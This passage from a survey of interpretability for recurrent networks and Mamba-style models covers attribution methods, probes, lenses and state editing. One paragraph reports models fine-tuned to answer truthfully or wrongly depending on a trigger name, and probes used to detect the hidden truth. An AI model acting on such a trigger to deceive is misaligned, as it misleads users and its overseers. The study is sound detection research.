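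*A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) uses nearly the same grid as Puiutta and Veith. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2019) instead classifies studies by the method, the linguistic information sought and the part of the network examined, which makes hidden states a separate category. *Explainable AI for Time Series Classification* (Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues, 2022) separates explanations based on single time points, on subsequences and on whole examples. None of these three schemes needs to cover actions that change later inputs.

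*Recurrent neural networks as versatile tools of neuroscience research* (Barak, 2017) describes how neuroscientists train a recurrent network on a task and then reverse-engineer it to generate hypotheses about the brain. They mainly study the network's dynamics and do not aim to explain its decisions to users.

None of these surveys brings recurrent networks and agents together. The overview by Baier and colleagues has the widest scope, but it mentions finite-state machines only as one way to represent a policy after training. Cheng and colleagues include language models tuned by reinforcement learning, and some such models are now partly recurrent, but none of their four levels concerns the information a model carries from one step to the next.

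## Which past inputs drove a recurrent network's output

Attribution methods score how much each earlier input contributed to one output of a network. In a recurrent network, the input at each step is usually a word or a measurement, represented as a list of numbers, and the step's score is the sum of the scores of those numbers. Different methods can disagree sharply about the same network. In tests where the right answer is known, some methods fail even on an LSTM with a single memory cell.

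### Slopes, deletions and relevance

Gradient times input multiplies each input by the rate at which the output changes with it:

```
R_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i
```

Here f is the output to explain, such as the score for "negative review", and R_i is the relevance of input i. One forward and one backward pass are enough to compute all the relevances. They add up to exactly f when f is a weighted sum of the inputs. For a curved f, the method uses only the slope at one point.

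Occlusion replaces an input with zero and runs the network again:

```
R_i = f(x) − f(x with x_i set to 0)
```

This needs one extra run per time step, and the altered sequence may be unlike anything in the training data.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the value of f back as credit, and its usual rule for a linear layer z_j = Σ_i z_i w_ij + b_j is:

```
R_i = Σ_j  [ z_i w_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) ] · R_j
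```

Each unit below receives relevance in proportion to what it added to the unit above. If two units contribute 3 and −1 to a total of 2, and the unit above has relevance 2, they receive 3 and −1. The small number ε prevents division by values near zero, but both ε and the constants b_j absorb a little relevance. Relevance passes unchanged through tanh and similar functions.

The scores can differ widely, as they do for the maze agent from earlier sections. Its input is a cue of +1 followed by nine zeros, and the output to explain is the state at the junction.

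| Recurrent weight | State at the junction | Gradient times input | Occlusion | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.025 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.00015 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Gradient times input misses the cue in the agent that remembers it, because the gradient has vanished. Occlusion can miss a cue that is repeated. If the agent with weight 1.5 receives the cue twice in a row, hiding either copy still leaves the state near 0.86, so both copies score about zero. LRP gives the first copy 0.46 and the second 0.40.

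### Splitting relevance at a gate

The linear rule doesn't cover an LSTM's gates, which multiply. For a product z_j = z_g · z_s of a gate and a signal, researchers have tried four rules:

```
signal-take-all:  R_g = 0                              R_s = R_j
proportional:     R_g = z_g / (z_g + z_s) · R_j        R_s = z_s / (z_g + z_s) · R_j
absolute:         R_g = |z_g| / (|z_g| + |z_s|) · R_j  R_s = |z_s| / (|z_g| + |z_s|) · R_j
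half each:        R_g = R_j / 2                        R_s = R_j / 2
```

Suppose a cell contains 2, the forget gate is 0.5, the input gate is 0.8 and the candidate content is −0.5. The new cell value is 0.5 × 2 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.6. If the cell's relevance is also 0.6, the linear rule gives 1.0 to the old content and −0.4 to the new. The four rules then divide the −0.4 as follows.

| Rule | Input gate (0.8) | Candidate (−0.5) |
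|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0 | −0.40 |
| Proportional | −1.07 | +0.67 |
| Absolute | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Half each | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The proportional rule gives the candidate a positive score even though it lowered the cell's value, because a positive gate and a negative signal nearly cancel in the denominator.

The choice matters more over many steps. If the gate and the signal each get half the relevance, the old content loses half its relevance at every step back, even when the forget gate is fully open. After ten steps, less than 0.1 per cent remains on that path, and the rest has gone to the gates and the inputs that set them. For signal-take-all, *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* derives, at least for a simplified cell, that the relevance of old content shrinks only by the product of the forget gates, which is also the fraction of that content left in the cell.

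Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, introduced signal-take-all, which assigns all of a product's relevance to the signal and none to the gate. They argue that the rule still accounts for the gate, because the gate has already affected the size of the product and therefore how much relevance reaches it from above. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* adds a mathematical argument. A sigmoid gate never reaches zero, so the nearest point where the product vanishes is where the signal is zero, and a first-order expansion around that point assigns nothing to the gate.

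### Splitting the state itself

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, introduced contextual decomposition, which works forwards and can score a phrase as well as a word. At every step it splits the LSTM's hidden state and cell into two parts:

```
h_t = β_t + γ_t
c_t = β^c_t + γ^c_t
```

β comes from the chosen phrase alone, and γ from everything else, including interactions between the phrase and other words. When two split quantities meet at a gate, the method multiplies out the brackets. Products of phrase with phrase, or of phrase with a constant term, go to β, and products that involve other words go to γ. The phrase's score is the output layer's weights applied to the final β.

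The squashing functions are harder, because the tanh of a sum is not a sum of tanhs. The method averages over the orders in which the terms could arrive. For two terms:

```
L(y1) = ½ · [ tanh(y1) + ( tanh(y1 + y2) − tanh(y2) ) ]
```

If both terms are 1, each receives 0.48, and together they make tanh(2), or 0.96.

Murdoch and colleagues give the example "used to be my favorite" from a negative Yelp review. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while the other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. They also took film reviews in which a long passage has the opposite sentiment to the whole, and measured how well each method separated positive passages from negative ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, contextual decomposition reached 0.74, gradient times input 0.61, occlusion 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.33. Integrated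 gradients averages the slope along a path from a reference input to the real one. These results compare each method with people's labels for the passages, which may differ from how the network treated them.

The split is also approximate. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) points out that the method can't compute a word's effect exactly because words interact nonlinearly, and that dividing credit between a phrase and its interactions adds further error.

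### Adding and subtracting

Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, built a task in which the correct relevance is known. Each time step has two entries. At two random steps, a and b, the first entry holds a number and the second is zero. At all other steps the first entry is zero and the second holds an irrelevant number:

```
first entry:   0    0    n_a  0    0    n_b  0
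second entry:  n_1  n_2  0    n_4  n_5  0    n_7
```

*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* trains LSTMs on sequences containing two numbers, n_a and n_b. The network must output n_a + n_b in the addition task and n_a − n_b in the subtraction task. The numbers in the addition task can be positive or negative, with absolute values between 0.5 and 1, while those in the subtraction task are all positive. An LSTM with one memory cell and 17 weights can solve either task. According to the paper's appendix, about half the training runs for addition and a third of those for subtraction found a good solution. The paper tests 50 accurate networks per task, each on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps, which are longer than any in training.

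With a correct method, the relevance of step a should rise with n_a. The relevance of step b should rise with n_b when the task is addition and fall with n_b when it is subtraction. All other steps should get zero relevance. The table gives the correlation between relevance and number, and the share of total absolute relevance that fell on steps a and b. Each figure is an average over 50 networks.

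| Method | Add: n_a | Add: n_b | Add: share | Subtract: n_a | Subtract: n_b | Subtract: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.98 | −0.99 | 98% |
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.99 | −0.69 | 25% |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.99 | −0.99 | 99% |
| LRP, proportional | 0.01 | 0.10 | 18% | 0.03 | −0.08 | 15% |
| LRP, absolute | 0.07 | 0.12 | 18% | 0.01 | −0.23 | 15% |
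| LRP, half each | 0.29 | 0.51 | 54% | 0.08 | −0.29 | 42% |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | −0.26 | −0.50 | 49% |

The team also checked whether the relevances of steps a and b added up to the network's output. On the subtraction task, the mean squared error was below 0.001 for the two methods that passed and 0.04 to 0.05 for the other five. The variance of n_a − n_b is about 0.04, so those five did no better than scores that always sum to zero.

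Addition is easy because order doesn't matter. The network can total the first entries and ignore everything else, so removing a number changes the answer by that number. In subtraction, how the network treats a number depends on whether another came before it, so its gates have to respond to the order.

Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion fails because the networks were trained only on inputs with two relevant numbers and behave unpredictably when one is missing. The input format may be another reason. Zeroing an irrelevant step produces the pair (0, 0), which never occurs in training and has the same second entry as the relevant steps, so a network could treat it as a relevant number with value zero. That mistake is harmless when the task is addition, but when the task is subtraction it could make the network treat the real first number as the second. This would explain why three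 quarters of occlusion's relevance fell on irrelevant steps.

For contextual decomposition, the team suspects that saturated gates cause the problem. If a tanh receives two terms that each equal 3, either term alone would give 0.995, but the averaging formula assigns each of them 0.5. The method's results also varied widely between networks that all solved the task, with a standard deviation of 0.39 for the first number.

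Gradient times input passes because the answer is still a weighted sum of the numbers once their positions are fixed. The slope is about +1 for the first number and −1 for the second, so multiplying each slope by its input recovers each number's contribution. Signal-take-all passes because these small networks carry the numbers in the signal and use the gates mainly for control. But *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* reports that the rule's results get worse as the LSTM gains memory cells, possibly because the gates then store some of the numbers too.

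### Deleting words

Arras and colleagues also tested the methods on an LSTM that sorts film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive, with only 46 per cent accuracy. They deleted up to three words from each of 1,849 sentences. In correctly classified sentences, they deleted the words with the highest relevance first, which should lower accuracy. In misclassified sentences, they started with the words that scored lowest for the true class, which should raise it. The scale below sets random deletion at 0 and occlusion by change in probability at 100.

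| Method | Correct sentences | Misclassified sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion by change in class score | 96 | 50 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 97 | 49 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| LRP, proportional | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, absolute | −1 | −1 |
| LRP, half each | −3 | 3 |

Contextual decomposition and occlusion failed at subtraction but do well on review sentiment. Judging sentiment may be closer to addition, since word order mattered little to Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's Yelp network. Gradient times input does worse than before because a review score is not a simple weighted sum. Signal-take-all LRP is the only method near the top in both tests, and it needs only one backward pass. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* cites independent support from a test in which the relevant word was the subject that determined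 whether a verb was singular or plural. The two best methods in that test were LRP and the related method DeepLIFT, both using signal-take-all.

The deletion test favours occlusion, which ranks words by almost the same operation that the test performs. Deleting words also leaves broken sentences, so a drop in accuracy may partly reflect that damage. And the test checks only how words are ranked. It can't settle whether "favorite" counted for or against a review that says "used to be my favorite", because deleting the word destroys the phrase. The arithmetic test avoids these problems, but Arras and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient, because it can cast doubt on a method that fails but can't show that a method that passes will work on a larger network.

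Heat maps from a method that passes can still help find errors. The review network misread the sentence "it never fails to engage us" as negative. Signal-take-all relevance showed that "fails" had dominated the prediction and "never" had contributed little, although the same network handled "never engages us" correctly.

### Features and time steps together

Each transaction in a bank record has many features, such as the amount, the device and the client's age. An analyst may want to know which features mattered, which transactions mattered, or which feature of which transaction. TimeSHAP, which Bento, Saleiro and colleagues introduced in 2021, scores all three with Shapley values by rerunning the network on many combinations of real values and uninformative background values. Because each additional event doubles the number of combinations, the method groups older events together once their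 joint contribution is small.

The team applied it to a recurrent network that detects account takeovers. In the sequences the network flagged, the latest event accounted for 41 per cent of the score on average, and older events mattered so little that the team could shorten the sequences to a tenth of their length. The client's age also had a surprisingly large weight, and the team then confirmed that the network raised more false alarms for older clients.

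In a wider test, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail et al., 2020) applied many attribution methods to recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks. It used synthetic time series in which the team knew which features carried a signal at which steps. The methods generally did not reliably identify the important features over time. The team attributed this mainly to confusing when something mattered with which feature mattered. Scoring the time steps first and then the features within them improved the results substantially.

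In *TIMING* (2025), Jang, Kim and Yang criticize the usual deletion test because it removes all the top-ranked points at once. If one point raised the prediction by 2 and another lowered it by 2, removing both changes nothing, so a method that correctly found both gets no credit. They proposed measures that track how the prediction changes when points are removed one at a time. On these measures, plain integrated gradients, an older method, beat newer ones. Some of the reported progress in time-series attribution may therefore be an effect of the test.

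### Relevance in state-space models

Mamba's coefficients A_t, B_t and C_t depend on the input, so a word can matter either for what it adds to the state or for how much of the earlier state it preserves. This complicates attribution, which the linear recurrence of state-space models should otherwise make easier.

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, started from gradient times input and looked for the places where the total relevance changes on the way back. They found three and repaired each by treating part of the calculation as a constant:

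```
activation:  y = x · [σ(x)]
recurrence:  h_t = [A_t] h_{t-1} + [B_t] x_t,   y_t = [C_t] h_t
gate:        y = ½ (z_A · z_B) + ½ [z_A · z_B]
```

The square brackets mark what the backward pass holds fixed. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) notes that propagation through the recurrence is unproblematic once its coefficients are fixed, because the recurrence is then linear. However, a word then gets no credit for its effect on the coefficients, much as an LSTM's gates get no credit under the signal-take-all rule.

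The team scored each method by deleting inputs in order of relevance, once starting with the least relevant and once with the most relevant, and comparing the effects. On an image model, MambaLRP scored 4.7, the best attention-based method 2.7, and gradient times input about zero. Without the repair to the recurrence, MambaLRP's score fell to 0.14. The method also found some evidence of long memory in a Mamba model that summarised texts of up to 8,192 tokens. Most of the relevant tokens were among the last few, but some were spread throughout the text.

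At Mamba's output gate, splitting relevance equally between the gate and the signal scored higher than giving it all to the signal, with 1.98 versus 1.58 on film reviews and 4.7 versus 3.6 on images. In LSTMs, giving it all to the signal worked better. The team's explanation is that the equal split stays closer to the direction of the gradient. The architecture probably matters too. Mamba's output gate lies outside the recurrence, so relevance is halved once per block rather than once per time step, and the gate is not a sigmoid confined between 0 and 1.

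MambaLRP does badly on a different test. Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LaTIM*, trained models to copy a sequence, so that the correct source of every output token is known. Their method unrolls the recurrence and reads off what token j contributed to the output at position i:

```
C_i · A_i · A_{i-1} · ... · A_{j+1} · B_j · x_j
```

Before the recurrence, a convolution mixes neighbouring tokens and an activation function transforms the mixture. The function's output can't be divided exactly among those tokens, so for Mamba-1 the split is approximate unless developers remove the function and retrain the model. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, versions of LaTIM scored 0.85 to 0.88 on Mamba-1, an attention-based method scored 0.84 and MambaLRP scored 0.40. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MambaLRP, which was designed to explain a model's final score, not to trace which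 token each position draws on. But it shows that a method with a good deletion score can still fail to find the source of a copied token.

Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, give up the fixed coefficients. Their method explains the difference between the output for an image and the output for a reference image, and it shares credit between the coefficients and the content. For a product ab, with reference values a⁰ and b⁰ and changes Δa and Δb, the shares are:

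```
R_a = b⁰ Δa + ½ Δa Δb
R_b = a⁰ Δb + ½ Δa Δb
```

This formula also helps explain the disagreement over gate rules. Suppose a gate of 0.5 multiplies a signal of 4 to give 2. If the reference has the same gate but a signal of zero, the signal gets credit for the whole 2, as in the signal-take-all rule. If both are zero in the reference, each gets credit for 1, as in the half-each rule. The right split therefore depends on the reference, which the older rules leave unstated.

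Kakati and Puhan tested the method on VMamba, which scans an image in four directions. The method beat MambaLRP when they replaced deleted pixels with the average colour, but only matched it when they used a blurred version of the image. The scores added up almost exactly to the output difference, yet they did not predict what happened when the researchers intervened on the corresponding parts of the model. Conservation of the total therefore doesn't guarantee that each score is a causal effect.

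### Moving reward back to the steps that earned it

RUDDER (Arjona-Medina et al., 2018) uses attribution to train agents whose reward comes only at the end of a long episode. It trains an LSTM to predict the final return from the full record of states and actions. It then divides the prediction among the steps and gives the agent each step's share as an immediate reward. For example, if the predicted return jumps from 1 to 9 when the agent picks up a key, the agent can receive a reward of 8 at that step.

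*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* explains why redistributing reward helps. The best policies stay the same, and in the ideal case the expected future reward is zero at every step. Q(s, a) is then the average immediate reward for action a in state s, which is much easier to estimate than a sum over all possible futures. RUDDER's inventors reported large speed-ups on artificial tasks with delayed rewards and higher scores on Atari games, most clearly in games where rewards come late.

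An ordinary LSTM's output is hard to trace to past inputs because a later input can erase an earlier contribution through the forget gate or reveal it through the output gate. The simplified LSTM in the moneybag game therefore has neither gate. It still has input gates, so the choice of LRP rule matters. Signal-take-all would give the agent no reward for fetching the moneybag. The proportional and half-each rules reward even the moves that lead to it, though a little relevance stays in the gate at the first step and never reaches an action. The researchers compared the redistributed rewards but did not train agents on them, so it is unknown how much the better redistribution would speed up learning in this game.

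## What the hidden state stores

Attribution can show that a word ten steps back affected an output, but not how the network stored it. To find that out, researchers examine the hidden state. They began with single LSTM units whose activity was easy to interpret, and now study language models whose state contains millions of numbers.

### From single units to hypotheses

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) trained LSTMs to predict text one character at a time. They found individual memory cells that kept track of quotation marks, brackets or the length of the current line. The LSTMs outperformed n-gram models, which predict each character from a fixed number of preceding ones, and the researchers traced this advantage to long-range structure of this kind. But a cell that switches on inside quotation marks is only correlated with them, and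 searching for interpretable cells leaves the rest of the network unexplained.

To continue "The keys on the old wooden table" with the right verb form, a language model must remember that the subject is plural, although the nearest noun is singular. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues found that two "number units" carried most of the information about grammatical number over long distances. Other units, called syntax units, tracked the structure of the sentence and partly controlled the number units. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) reports that the activity of one syntax unit followed the link between the main subject and its verb across various sentence constructions. Such a signal could make the number units store the subject's number and release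 it at the verb.

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, started from hypotheses about the computation instead of from individual units. They trained networks to work out nested sums and found that plots of the hidden state did not reveal how the recurrent networks did it. So they wrote down possible strategies, derived what the state should contain at each step under each one, and trained classifiers to predict those quantities from the state. For 5 − (2 + 3), a network that keeps a running total would hold 5, then 3, then 0 as it reads the numbers. One that works out the bracket separately would store the 5, build up the bracket's subtotal from 2 to 5, and subtract at the end. If a classifier can recover the running total from the state but not the bracket's subtotal,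 the running total is the better hypothesis.

### What a probe can establish

Such a classifier is a probe. To train one, researchers run the network on labelled sequences, record the hidden state h at the step of interest, and leave the network's weights alone. They then adjust only the probe's own weights w and constant b until

```
p = σ(w · h + b)
```

matches the labels, and measure its accuracy on sequences it has not seen. High accuracy means that the information is in the state and that a weighted sum can extract it.

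A probe can read information from the hidden state that the network does not use. Suppose the maze agent had a second hidden unit that recorded the colour of the first wall, and the layer that chooses the turn gave this unit a weight of zero. A probe could read the colour perfectly, but changing the colour would never alter a turn.

A failed probe is also hard to interpret. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) describes GRUs trained to memorise a sequence of tokens and then repeat it. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 hidden units, encoded the token at each position by magnitude instead of direction, in onion-like layers. The number 4.72 similarly stores the digits 4, 7 and 2. Subtracting the 4 and multiplying the remainder by ten gives 7.2, which reveals the 7, but multiplying by a fixed weight and adding a constant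 can't turn every such number into its second digit. A linear probe would therefore miss information that the network can retrieve, and an edit along any one direction would affect the tokens stored for several positions. Networks with 128 or more units learned a separate linear subspace for each position, so the problem may be worst in networks with little spare capacity.

Some controls make a successful probe more informative. Training the same probe on shuffled labels, or on an untrained copy of the network, shows how high it can score without relying on anything the network learned. Testing the probe on a different kind of input from the one it was trained on can reveal that it relies on a shortcut. Only an intervention can show that the network uses the information.

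### Transformer tools on recurrent language models

Most tools for interpreting language models come from work on transformers. Each transformer layer adds its output to the current token's vector, called the residual stream. Layers in Mamba, a recurrent language model, do the same. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) uses this similarity to try three transformer tools on Mamba and on RWKV, another recurrent model.

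One tool converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into a prediction of the next token:

```
logit lens:  scores = U · norm(h)
tuned lens:  scores = U · norm(A h + b)
```

Here h is the residual stream after a given layer, norm rescales it, and U is the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for every token. The logit lens applies U directly. The tuned lens first applies a correction, defined by A and b, that researchers train for each layer so that the lens's prediction resembles the model's final prediction. As in transformers, the tuned lens was more accurate than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. In Mamba's earliest layers, however, both lenses mostly returned the token the model had just read, because Mamba uses the same matrix to encode input tokens and score output tokens.

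Steering had a weaker effect. Paulo and colleagues built each steering vector from pairs of multiple-choice answers, one showing a behaviour such as sycophancy and one not. They subtracted the average activation for answers without the behaviour from the average for answers with it, then added a multiple of this vector to the model's activations as it ran. The largest change in the probability of any behaviour was 0.15 for a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba and 0.2 for a transformer of similar size trained on the same data. Steering had little or no effect on sycophancy or refusal in either model.

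The team also computed steering vectors for the recurrent state. Adding one built from "Use French" and "Write in English" to RWKV's state, at the last token before its reply, made the model tell a story in French. Steering the state and the residual stream together worked only slightly better than steering either alone. That makes sense if changing the residual stream already alters the state passed to later tokens.

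The last tool was a probe for correct answers in models that give wrong ones. The team fine-tuned models to answer truthfully when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and wrongly when it contained "Bob". They trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. The published version, *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (2025), reports scores where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A standard linear probe scored 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on the transformer. Because the models answered the Bob prompts wrongly, a probe that only predicted their output would have scored below chance. A detector that flagged the Bob prompts as unusual did slightly worse on Mamba (0.79) than on the transformer (0.84).

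These results support using transformer tools on recurrent models. But apart from state steering, they concern the residual stream, which transformers also have, so they provide little evidence about what the recurrent state contains.

### The Jacobian lens

Wang and Reid adapted a newer transformer tool, the Jacobian lens, to read the recurrent state directly. It estimates which words a given state makes the model more likely to produce:

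```
J      = average of ∂Z / ∂s_t over prompts and positions
scores = U · norm(J s_t)
```

Here s_t is the state of one layer after token t, written as one long vector, and Z is the sum of the model's final-layer vectors at the current and later tokens. The derivative measures how a small change in each entry of the state would alter Z. Its value depends on the prompt, so the researchers averaged it over 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, each cut to 128 tokens. This gives one fixed matrix J per layer. Multiplying a state by J converts it into the form of a final-layer vector, which the model's output matrix turns into a ranked list of words. Unlike a probe, the lens uses no concept labels, so it can't simply learn the task.

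A state affects the output along two routes, through the layer's output at the current token and through the layer's later states. The full-path lens includes both routes, while the readout-only lens includes only the first. If a state has a single entry that keeps 0.8 of its value at each step and passes straight to the output, raising it by 1 adds 1 to the current output, 0.8 to the next and 0.64 to the one after. Summed over these three steps, the full-path derivative is 2.44 and the readout-only derivative is 1. In a real model, the readout-only lens still includes effects that reach later tokens through later layers.

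The method suits state-space models because their update is linear in the state. In the maze agent that remembers its cue, the gradient vanishes, so the full-path lens would not capture the route through later states.

To test the lens, Wang and Reid used prompts that require an unstated intermediate concept, such as the result of the first step in a two-step sum. They scored each concept by its best rank in any layer's word list. The score is 1 for first place, about 0.5 for tenth, and 0 for any rank outside the top hundred. The table gives average scores for a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters.

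| Task | Residual stream, Jacobian lens | Residual stream, tuned lens | State, Jacobian lens | State and residual stream combined | State with entries scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | 0.475 | 0.441 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.021 |
| Translation between languages | 0.362 | 0.446 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.056 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.666 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.164 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.049 |
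| Association | 0.058 | 0.036 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.022 |
| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.279 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.040 |

The state gave better readings than the residual stream on all six tasks. The gap on order of operations is partly due to the choice of lens, since the tuned lens reads much more from the residual stream on that task than the Jacobian lens does. On typo correction, the state's advantage is large whichever lens is used.

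The last column is a control that applies the lens after rearranging the state's entries in a fixed random order, which keeps all the numbers but breaks their match with J. If high scores came only from having so many numbers and layers to choose from, they would stay high after scrambling, but most fell close to zero. The evidence is weakest for poetry, where the real state scores only 0.101 and the scrambled state still scores 0.049.

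The hidden state can also hold a concept while that concept is not visible in the residual stream. In the question about the U.S. state where the Space Needle stands, "Seattle" ranked first in one layer's hidden state from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top hundred in every layer while the model processed "its northern border", then returned. But not every relevant concept shows up in the hidden state. When the model had to give the number of the month whose birthstone is emerald, "May" appeared late in the residual stream and never reached the hidden state's top hundred, yet the model answered correctly.

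After Mamba-2 processed a list of 80 words, an average of 6.7 earlier words appeared among the top five in at least one layer's reading of its state. This average depends heavily on how many layers are read. For Mamba-1, it rose from 0.3 to 7.5 when the researchers read all 63 layers instead of a few, so it measures what the lens can recover, not the size of the model's memory.

### From reading the state to changing it

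The lens also gives a direction in the state for each word, which makes intervention possible. If a and b are the directions for the current and the desired concept, both scaled to length one, Wang and Reid changed the state as follows:

```
s' = s + |s · a| (b − a)
```

The absolute value makes the edit always push from a towards b. An earlier method, which swaps the state's components along the two directions, can push the wrong way. In one test, the model was about to name one member of a category, such as Canada for a country, and the edit was meant to steer it towards another, such as Brazil. Applying the edit to Mamba-2's state alone brought the target into the top five predictions in 258 of 335 trials. The swap did so in 1 trial, and random edits of the same size did so in none.

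The edits were far better at making a model say a word than at getting it to answer two-step questions, which require it to reason from the new concept. Editing the state alone produced the requested answer in 2 of 90 trials on Mamba-2, compared with 1 of 90 without any edit. On Mamba-3 it succeeded in 16 of 90, but also editing the residual stream reduced this to zero. The unedited models answered only 25 and 27 of the original questions correctly, so weak models may account for some of the failures.

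The researchers also deleted up to ten of the most prominent lens directions from Mamba-2's state at every token in all the middle layers, and all 37 previously correct answers stayed correct. The model may have had copies of the deleted information elsewhere, or it may not have needed those directions. A word that the lens can read from the state may therefore play no part in how the model reaches its answer.

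In another experiment, a word's direction was inserted into the state and the model was asked to name the "injected thought". The Nemotron 3.5 hybrid named the word in 93 of 99 trials and Mamba-2 in 4 of 99. The prompt already contained the start of the answer, including a statement that the model had detected a thought. The test therefore measures whether inserted content can reach the output, not whether the model notices the insertion.

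### How Mamba recalls a fact

A complete account of a memory would explain how the model writes information into its state, stores it there and retrieves it. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this for one synthetic task. The model reads pairs such as A 6, B 3 and C 7, then receives a key such as C and must output 7.

In the circuit they describe, a short convolution first places each token beside the one before it, so that the key is available when the value arrives. The state then adds up products of value vectors v and key vectors k, and a query vector q picks out one of them:

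```
H   = v_1 k_1ᵀ + v_2 k_2ᵀ + ...
H q = v_1 (k_1 · q) + v_2 (k_2 · q) + ...
```

If the keys are perpendicular vectors of length one, every term except the matching one is zero. But 1,000 such keys would need vectors with 1,000 entries. Shorter vectors can only be nearly perpendicular, which leaves some interference. With keys (1, 0) and (0.1, 0.995) and values 6 and 3, a query for the first key returns 6.3 instead of 6. Koren and colleagues compare the state to a hash table, a data structure that stores items under compressed versions of their keys.

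Several findings support the circuit. The trained weights had the structure it predicts. The raw state looked like noise, but using the model's weights to expand it back to the full vocabulary revealed the stored pairs as entries in a table. Removing the convolution from a simplified model with near-perfect recall made the model fail completely.

The interference also leads to a formula for the probability of correct recall after a single query:

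```
P ≈ Φ( √( N D / (F + N) ) − √(2 ln V) )
```

F is the number of stored pairs, V the vocabulary size, D the width of the model's token vectors and N the size of the state for each channel. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. With V = 1,024, D = 64 and N = 16, the formula gives 97 per cent for 16 pairs, 81 per cent for 32 and 44 per cent for 64. Trained models followed the curve closely, although the team kept the best of several training runs at each size to find out what a model of that size could store. The theory covers a linear Mamba without gates. Full Mamba models followed a curve of the same shape only after the team fitted one constant.

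### Why retrieval fails in larger models

Limited capacity can't fully explain poor recall. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) gave Mamba-2 models a person's name followed by a long phone book, then asked for that person's number. Since the name comes first, the model needs to keep only ten digits from the phone book. The larger of the two models, with 8 billion parameters, carries about 59 million values from one token to the next, yet its accuracy fell as the phone book grew. Adding the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled its accuracy on long phone books.

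To narrow down the cause, the team replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions, so that a linear probe could identify the stored item. When the entry had the flag, the probe could read the right profession from the state more easily and in earlier layers. So the trouble arose when the model wrote to the state, not when it read from it.

Mamba computes a step size from each token, and the larger the step size, the more of the old state it replaces with that token. Yarden and colleagues recorded the step sizes for the ten target digits in the flagged version and copied them into a run without the flag, a technique called patching. This raised accuracy almost to the flagged level. Copying in the other direction lowered the flagged version's accuracy to the unflagged level. Multiplying the step sizes for those ten digits by a constant could bring accuracy close to 100 per cent or, with a constant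 below one, close to zero.

Further probes suggested why the model sets these values badly. With the flag, a probe could tell the target entry from the others within one or two layers. Without it, this took nearly ten layers, and the step sizes began to reflect the difference only several layers after that. By then the model had passed some of the layers where patching helped most. The team treated probe accuracy as correlational and relied on patching for causal claims. Together, the probes and patching make this one of the more convincing explanations of a failure in a recurrent language model, though the evidence comes from one artificial task.

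Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, tried to use a diagnosis of state-space models to improve their performance generally. In a Mamba with 130 million parameters, they identified layer 20 as a bottleneck and looked there for components that varied strongly with the step size. They multiplied the most important ones by 5 and others by 2 while the model ran. They report an average gain of 8.27 per cent across seven models and six benchmarks, with settings chosen separately for each model.

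The evidence for a narrow bottleneck is weaker than that figure suggests. The method selected 668 of 768 components and amplified 590 of them, which is most of the layer. For Mamba itself, the team reports an average gain of 23.32 per cent but a largest gain of 17.5 per cent, on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval. The average can't exceed the largest gain unless the two figures are in different units. Yet in the team's comparison of layers on IFEval, steering layer 20 left accuracy unchanged at 72.5 per cent. Steering the neighbouring layers lowered it, so amplification does seem to do less harm at layer 20.

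### Sparse autoencoders

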